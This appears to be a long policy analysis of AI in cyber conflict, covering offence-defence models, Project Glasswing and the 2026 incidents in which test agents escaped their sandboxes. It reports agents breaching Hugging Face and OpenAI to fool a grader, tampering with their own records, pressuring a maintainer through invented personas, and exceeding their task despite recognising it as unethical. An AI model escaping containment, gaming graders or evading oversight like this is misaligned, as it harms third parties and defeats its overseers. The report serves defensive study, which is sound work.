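Microsoft had released a patch a month before the EternalBlue exploit appeared, and patched machines were safe from it. Exposure therefore ruins an exploit as well as spreading it. In Richardson's equations, this loss of value has the same effect as increasing a or b, which helps the race to settle. AI-assisted patching should speed up the loss. Arms control is also harder for exploits than for missiles, because a state cannot show inspectors its exploits without risking their value, while a missile still works after it has been counted.

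Companies build much of the capability, mostly for customers who want better software, whereas governments paid for battleships and could stop paying. A coding model gets better at finding flaws whether or not any state feels threatened, because businesses buy it to write and repair programs. This corresponds to a large, constant g on both sides, with most of the money coming from outside the military. This source of growth would remain even if a treaty ended the militaries' fear of each other.

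### Is "arms race" the right term?

The race metaphor is misleading, as historians have complained, because an arms race has no finishing line. A state that expects to "win" may accept risks for a final victory that never comes. Smith quotes a more basic objection from the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who called the idea that rivals arm in reaction to each other "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and explained weapons programmes by each country's domestic interests. His explanation fits the commercial growth of coding models rather well.

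Calling the competition an arms race can also help cause one. Rendall and colleagues write that many Americans already believe their country is in an AI race with China. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. Talk of a race makes each side less confident that the other will wait, which in the assurance game is enough to make waiting a bad choice.

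But that warning concerns superintelligence, and the evidence of competition in cyber conflict is stronger. The US Army is buying AI agents for attack, and Anthropic has documented a campaign that it attributes to the Chinese state. Avoiding the word "race" would not change either fact, and a government that ignored real preparations to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy would be no safer.

Biologists use "arms race" in a way that avoids part of this dispute. Smith describes a 1979 paper by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs on foxes and rabbits, which are in a Red Queen race that neither planned. Rivals as different as predator and prey can be in an arms race without collecting the same weapons or comparing totals. Intruders and defenders are rivals of this kind. When intruders find a new way in, defenders patch it or build a better alarm, and the intruders then look elsewhere.

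The term "arms race" accurately describes the contest between intruders and defenders. The United States and China, however, may not be automating their attacks mainly in response to each other, since commercial progress and shortages of skilled staff also push both to automate. The distinction affects what a government should buy. A government that confuses the two contests may respond to a rise in break-ins by building more attacking agents, which would alarm its rivals and leave its own software unpatched.

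## Does automation favour attackers or defenders?

Whether attackers or defenders prevail depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If a company must spend $3 million on security to stop an attack that costs $1 million, the attacker has the advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. They give the example of a border wall. Attackers can go through any gap, so half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one. France left the Belgian border out of its Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and the German army invaded through Belgium in 1940. If France and Germany had both had twice the resources, France would plausibly have done better.

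### A program with ten flaws

Suppose a program contains N = 10 flaws, and each unit of effort by the attacker (A) or the defender (D) finds one of them at random. The attacker gets a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the expected number is

zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender missed. With equal effort on both sides, this gives:

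| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort mostly helps the attacker. Above five units of effort, it helps the defender, who has by then found most of the flaws. The effort needed for defence changes in the same way. To hold the attacker to one expected zero-day, the defender needs 5 units when the attacker uses 2 and 8 when the attacker uses 5, but only 9 when the attacker uses 10.

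Better tools have the same effect as more effort, so in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model automation helps attackers first and defenders later. They assume that nobody adds new flaws and that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If both sides use the same AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender.

They also count a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, which is far too generous. Suppose that the defender repairs only a share f of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them. Then

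usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − f × min(N, D)) / N

Faster discovery of flaws helps the defender only if repair keeps up. Suppose there are ten flaws, both sides spend E units of effort looking for them, and ten units are enough to find them all. If the defender repairs a fraction f of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with E − fE²/10 flaws it can use, a number that peaks at E = 5/f. When f is below one half, the peak lies beyond ten units, so the attacker gains from every increase in effort by both sides. At f = 0.12, the attacker could still use 8.8 of the ten flaws if both sides found them all.

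### Why attackers may gain

Attackers need only one hole to get in, so defenders have to close every one to keep them out. This is the usual argument that attackers have the advantage, but it covers only the break-in. Somebody who breaks into a hospital's web server still has to reach the patient records, and defenders have a chance to stop them at each further step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on the company's programme for defenders, recommends measures that help whichever patch is missing, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

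A better argument that automation favours attackers is that they can tolerate more errors. An attempt is worth making if its chance of success is greater than its cost divided by the gain. Suppose a break-in is worth $10,000. A specialist whose attempts cost $2,000 each must succeed one time in five to break even, whereas an agent whose attempts cost $2 each needs to succeed only once in 5,000. An attacker trying thousands of targets can therefore tolerate invented findings and exploits that half work, as Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Small or unusual systems that once weren't worth a specialist's time also become worth attacking.

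A defensive agent can't fail as often as an attacking one, since a hospital would switch it off after a few wrong disconnections. But Zhuo and colleagues are describing criminals, who don't care which victims pay, and a spy trying to get into one particular ministry has fewer attempts.

Attackers also benefit from the time it takes to install patches, though the measurements are a few years old. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, put the average time from a patch's release to the first attack using the flaw at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. Around the same time, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. Attackers were therefore weeks ahead before current models existed. Those models have since made exploits much quicker to write (the Auto Exploit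 prototype often needed less than half an hour), but companies still have to wait for a convenient time to restart their servers.

The industry's disclosure rules are suited to slower attackers. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. At the pace Verizon measured, fewer than half of the flaws would be fixed by the time the details came out. Withholding the details after a patch is released also gives little protection, because attackers can discover the flaw from the patch.

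### Hospitals, utilities and volunteers

Some organisations take much longer than average to install patches. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner, and it can't restart the machine while a patient is inside. Water and power companies run control equipment for decades, sometimes after its maker has stopped issuing patches, and an update may mean interrupting supply. Many of these organisations have only a few technical staff, who also handle routine IT support. They have good reason to be careful, since a bad patch can take down a working service, as happened repeatedly in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

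Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, has a different shortage, of time to check reported flaws. Banks and hospitals depend on it, but the maintainers who decide what goes into each program are often volunteers, and AI has given them far more reports to read. In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, described five "confirmed" flaws that Mythos Preview had found in curl. Only one, a minor flaw, remained after hours of checking, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanner, of which the project rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

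False alarms take up more of a maintainer's time than an attacker's. An attacker can drop a bad lead as soon as the exploit fails, while a maintainer has to understand the report before rejecting it. Severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to read first. In one comparison that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of them. This saves the maintainers time, but it also lets attackers read the reports.

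### What defenders have that attackers lack

A software company can search its own code before outsiders see it, and one repair protects every customer who installs it. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in version 148. Open-source projects have less of this advantage because attackers can read the same code, though developers can still test a new version before releasing it.

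Companies that own their code can repair it without anyone else's permission. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available model, much faster than volunteers were patching open-source projects.

Developers can also avoid introducing certain flaws by choosing a different programming language. Languages such as C let a program write beyond the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory it has already given back, and an attacker can often use either error to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most such errors, either by blocking the program from being built or by stopping it when the error occurs. About two-thirds of the flaws with public records on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) are memory errors of this kind.

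Rewriting old software is expensive, but Google's experience with Android suggests that writing new code in memory-safe languages brings much of the benefit. Google switched to these languages for most new code and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, partly because the worst mistakes in old code tend to be found over time.

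Memory-safe languages don't prevent every flaw. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks when they need to, and Anthropic's list includes a memory error in Firecracker, a program written in Rust. The other third of the list is mostly logic errors, which no memory-safe language would catch. One critical flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine.

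Formal verification can deal with errors in logic. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. At that rate, a program of 4.9 million lines, the size of the largest one in the AI Cyber Challenge, would take more than 11,000 person-years.

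AI should greatly reduce the work of proving software correct, because a small checking program can reject any faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to decide what to prove. If the specification omits a password requirement, software can be proved correct and still let anyone in. Proofs also usually assume that the hardware works as described. For the next few years it makes more sense to verify small, critical components, such as encryption code, than whole systems.

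### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing has tested on a large scale whether a head start helps defenders. Anthropic's original announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that in April the company withheld Mythos Preview from the general public and gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

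In October, Anthropic reported that it and the members had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, as quoted in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It based this figure on a survey of only some of the members and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But it didn't report how many of these flaws were fixed, and outsiders can't check what a company like Microsoft finds and fixes in its own products.

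Outsiders can follow the open-source part, which Anthropic scans itself:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is normal delay, since many of the reports were recent. Maintainers also told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

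Checking the reports is another bottleneck. External security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the November findings, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, but Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. More than half of the reports went to maintainers without this review, some at the maintainers' own request. KIberblick's much smaller scanning service checks each finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. KIberblick says projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. It is advertising its own service, and projects can handle 120 reports more easily than 5,000, but the comparison suggests that sending fewer and better reports would help.

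Critics have overstated some of this. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*), which was fair at the time. In November VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reported 217 fixes. KIberblick explains that this figure covers only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every patch that Anthropic knows maintainers have released.

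VulnCheck also argues that the findings were of little use to attackers, because it has seen attackers exploit only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. But the number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time. VulnCheck counts the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates against the project too, and attributes them to other people finding and fixing the same flaws first. If so, the duplicates are good news for defenders, since separate searches are turning up the same flaws.

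The head start was short. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview released in June 2026. Neither model finished the hardest range. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Glasswing began. Barry measured a similar gap with a different open model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anyone can now run an AI of roughly this ability with its safeguards removed, while thousands of the flaws that Anthropic reported are still unpatched.

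*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October", including one in the GitLab coding platform. The wave reportedly strained emergency responders. Lambert regards this as the system working, because more people were being brought in to patch the internet, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

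The head start probably worked for companies that own their code and can ship updates quickly, but it did much less for open-source projects. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model but donated only $4 million to open-source organisations. It later added another $35 million in credits, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for volunteers' time. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promises to shift its support steadily from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches to users.

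### Should defenders train agents to attack?

Zhuo and colleagues argue that repairs alone won't be enough and defenders must train agents to attack. Filters, refusals and access rules can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Tools that only look for suspicious code are also poor at predicting which flaws attackers will use and how they will combine them. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want AI agents that test defences as hired hackers do, but at the scale of AI attacks.

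One proposal is to train attacking agents by trial and error on cyber ranges. Hacking suits this method because an exploit either works or fails, so nobody has to judge the result. To contain the agents, developers would isolate the ranges, record every action, and set access according to how capable each version is. The attacking agent would never leave the range, but developers would use its discoveries to write patches and tests, and to train separate agents that only detect and repair.

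Zhuo and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that criminals may be slow to adopt AI, but do not discuss the arms race. An agent that can break into copies of real systems is a weapon whatever its owner intends, and a rival that hears about it has reason to build one too. Somebody could steal it, as happened with the NSA's EternalBlue exploit. Isolation can also fail, as AISI found in July 2026 when agents it was testing acted against real organisations. The agents meant only for repair could probably attack too.

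This objection is more serious the further the defenders' agent would be ahead of what attackers already have. If attackers can already download something just as good, training another adds little to the race and gives defenders a realistic opponent to practise against. If the agent is far ahead, it may find flaws that no attacker could yet find, but its theft would do the most damage. The case for training is therefore clearest for agents that roughly match what criminals already have.

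Much of this capability will arrive even if nobody deliberately trains a model to attack. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general ability to write code and reason. Developers then have to decide who may use those skills. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. The Hacker News reports a test of 50 attack tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, in which the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with the basic defensive level. At the next level, for authorised break-in tests, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Vetting applicants is therefore very important, but strict vetting may also shut out small defenders who need the help.

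### What would settle the race

Programs keep gaining new flaws because developers keep adding code. Suppose developers add i flaws a month and defenders remove a share r of the open ones each month, where a flaw counts as removed once users have installed the patch. The number of open flaws then settles at i/r. If developers add 100 flaws a month and defenders remove a tenth of the open ones, it settles at 1,000. If AI doubled both the number of new flaws and the removal rate, there would still be 1,000 open flaws, though attackers would find them faster. Halving the number of new flaws and doubling the removal rate would cut the total to 250.

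AI may currently be raising i. The Hacker News quotes a finding that roughly 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security risk, and AI-written patches can also add flaws. Memory-safe languages and testing before release would lower i. Automatic updates, paying people to review patches, and replacing equipment that can no longer receive them would raise r. Most of this is ordinary maintenance, which organisations have always struggled to fund.

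Safer software also avoids the security dilemma, because rewriting a power grid's software in Rust doesn't look like preparing to attack. Critics of missile defence have long argued that a country safe from retaliation would feel freer to attack, and a suspicious rival might have the same worry about safer software, but no country is close to being that safe.

Some flaws will always remain, and stolen passwords work even against perfect code. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) therefore want defenders to plan to keep essential services running and recover quickly when attacks succeed. A hospital that can restore its systems in an afternoon has much less reason to pay a ransom, which makes attacking it less profitable. But recovery does not help with stolen patient records, which the hospital cannot take back.

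The balance will therefore probably differ between defenders for years. A browser maker that searches its own code and updates its users automatically may already benefit when both sides automate further. A water company with twenty-year-old controllers is far from benefiting, because finding more flaws in them will mostly help attackers until somebody pays to replace the equipment.

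## What did the AI agent intrusions of 2026 show?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when they attacked Hugging Face, where AI developers publish models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack, and Hugging Face had to fight it off. In some ways this accident was a better test than any that researchers have designed, because it involved a working company, whereas Zero Energy and the other cyber ranges had no security team and no customers.

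### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks in order to measure the models' full ability.

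The main dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and from a summary of Hugging Face's own timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Agents get out of the test environment and reach the internet. |
| 10 July | They look for a way into Hugging Face. |
| 11–12 July (a weekend) | They break in and spread through several internal systems. Hugging Face's security software raises alerts, but nobody connects them. |
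| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has already reported to law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator's rights over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. An alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | The two companies discover that they are investigating the same intruder. |
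| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing. OpenAI's account starts a day earlier, probably because it was still the evening of 8 July in California when the log began.

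Hugging Face wrote about a single "autonomous AI agent" because it saw only the commands that reached it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of the agents. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another through an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The recovered log contains 17,600 actions, or only about 25 for each of the 700 attacking agents, so it must cover a small part of what they did.

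The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no changes to the models or software it publishes. The agents were fairly cautious inside its network. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they ran every destructive cloud command in a trial mode that changes nothing, and that most of their actions failed.

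Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. By their account, within hours of finding one another the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. Both companies said instead that the agents were looking for the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably the better one, because it rests on some 1,300 records of the agents' own reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have.

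### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had two months of warnings. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed an internal server, and responders found that agents had taken it over. They shut the server down, repaired the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again within two days.

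On 27 June, people had the evidence, the authority and plenty of time to stop the test, but they misjudged what they were looking at. The problem was therefore different from the usual worry about human control, which concerns speed.

The companies gave conflicting accounts of who found the intruder. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had published its announcement and contacted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but would not name any.

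OpenAI's later report largely confirms Reuters's account. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff discovered on their own that agents were attacking OpenAI, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to learn that it was the attacker. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first inquiry to 16 July instead of 17 July, but gives the same order of events.

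Stopping the agents took longer still. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then they had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator's rights using material earlier agents left behind. OpenAI began disabling ExploitGym at once and reported that it had shut down all uses of the research model's family by 23 July. On 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

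### AI on the defending side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the detection. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts they had picked out revealed the intrusion. However, the company's fuller timeline shows that several layers of its defences had produced signals that the system did not rank as urgent, so nobody connected them while the agents were spreading. The busiest day of the intrusion was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

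Hugging Face was also lucky that the agents' activity fell before it cut them off. It recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July but only 3,892 from 12 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and that the attack had found little that would help fool the grader. Nobody knows how well the defence would have held up against agents with another week to run.

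AI helped the defenders most clearly after the intrusion. To remove an intruder for good, defenders have to learn which machines it reached and which credentials it took. Hugging Face had AI agents read the whole log of more than 17,000 events, put the events in order, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work. An investigator has to show the model real attack commands and ask what they do, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish this from an attacker's request. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

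Safeguards delayed the defenders, while OpenAI had switched them off for the agents that attacked. This doesn't mean models should help anyone who claims to be investigating a break-in. GTG-1002 posed as security firms, and attackers could just as easily pose as incident responders. Vetting defenders before an emergency is better, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. Hugging Face recommends having a capable open model tested and ready, and said the episode was not an argument against safeguards.

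The saving from days to hours is the company's own estimate, and fast analysis can be wrong. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse the agents' records with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that they did not catch for some time. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. Even so, they say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without it.

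Agents also leave confusing evidence. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the log was full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like real malicious software. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell which was which. (The article's writer helped to write the industry's post-mortem of the attack, and says so.)

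### Anthropic, AISI and Medicare

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, which took place across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests, had left the connection open.

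In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database because the company shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company and stopped after it identified the target as real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

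In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed. A second scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). In the most serious case, Out-Law News reports, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people online to put pressure on its maintainer. The attempt failed because the maintainer had to approve each change and refused, but open-source maintainers are already short of time. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it, but Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper as saying that the agents had been active since 25 July. None of their attempts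 succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in June, before any of these disclosures, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

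### Careless containment, or a warning about the agents?

Carelessness explains much of what happened. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had checked whether the test machines could reach the internet, and OpenAI restarted its tests three days after agents crashed a server. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, and it still believes proper isolation would have prevented them. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task when run with the standing instructions and software that its products use.

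The test itself made things worse. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If an agent has a large budget and cannot solve a task honestly, it will spend a long time looking for other ways to succeed.

But the agents had also been told to use only one specified flaw and that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part. The 700 attackers were only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but most of the others probably never found the board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking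 into parts of their environment to finish a task.

Anthropic changed its mind about its own incidents for similar reasons. In July it had accepted Mythos 5's statement that it believed everything it met was a simulation. Its researchers then restarted the model from various points in the record, with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to state that it might do harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the models as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards carrying on.

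Anthropic also built a simulated version of such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three ran in the same environment, so poor containment cannot explain the difference. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real internet, but AISI's test also suggests that poor containment is not the whole problem. As Anthropic notes, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape, and some still targeted real people.

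Better isolation would have prevented most of the harm, but the intrusions matter more as a warning. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". Schneier calls what the agents did "genie behavior". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect security controls alone to prevent repeats as agents improve.

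The intrusions are a warning about agents pursuing their assigned tasks too zealously rather than rebelling. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. Some of OpenAI's agents tampered with small parts of their own records, but in every case investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader rather than a person. That is only partly comforting, because organisations increasingly use automatic systems to supervise their agents.

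### From an accident to a deliberate attack

Ten months after GTG-1002's human-directed campaign, OpenAI's agents chose a victim, divided up the work and got deep into a defended commercial network with nobody directing them. OpenAI expects attackers to soon use groups of agents like this deliberately. A military or criminal user would have to remove the safeguards that block attacks, as the testers did, so these tests are probably a better guide to how attacking agents will behave than the products on sale.

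A state's operation would differ in other ways. Few attackers could run tens of thousands of agents on an unreleased model. The agents in July generated so much activity that they crashed a server, whereas a spy has to stay hidden for months. They also got much of their access from ordinary configuration mistakes at Hugging Face, which a military network may or may not share. They stopped when their runs ended, but a HACCA would have to pay for its own computing. Mythos 5 needed money for a phone number during its attack and failed to get any. The accidents are no evidence either way about sabotage, since the agents had no reason to break anything.

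The intrusions are better evidence of how hard it is to assign blame. Between 13 and 20 July, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that it had attacked anyone. If accused on 17 July, OpenAI would have denied the charge in good faith. The companies cleared this up in a day by comparing the stolen credentials and other traces each had found, which rival intelligence services would be very reluctant to do. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That is a guess, since hacking has rarely caused one. But a government that found foreign AI agents in its hospital network could not tell from the intrusion alone whether anyone had ordered it. Since July 2026, a government that had ordered such an intrusion could believably blame a test that went wrong.

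## How could an automated conflict escape the people who started it?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped because their test runs ended. Agents in a real conflict might not stop, because their operators would want them to keep working and an opponent would be trying to subvert them. Long before AI agents existed, people released programs that did far more than intended.

### Four programs that outran their makers

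Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, on 2 November 1988. He wanted to show how weak network security was and meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld his conviction. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* explains that Morris expected administrators to block the worm by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. A machine that returned "yes" 70 times would gain ten extra copies, all competing for its processor and trying to spread to more machines.

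Thousands of computers slowed down or stopped overnight. Morris and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. University programmers removed the worm from most sites within two days. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found no lasting damage. Its report *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) cites an estimate of $100,000 to $10 million in losses. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of the internet, is based on the assumption that every site was as vulnerable as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected.

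The Welchia worm of August 2003 was meant to protect computers from another worm, Blaster, which was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Welchia used the same flaw to enter a machine, delete Blaster and install Microsoft's patch, and then searched for more machines to fix. These searches produced so much traffic that they overwhelmed whole networks. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a Navy captain calls the result "an unintentional denial-of-service attack" on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet. Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, passed on a report that three-quarters of that network was unusable, and thought this should end all talk of "defensive worms". The Navy kept the network running, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003).

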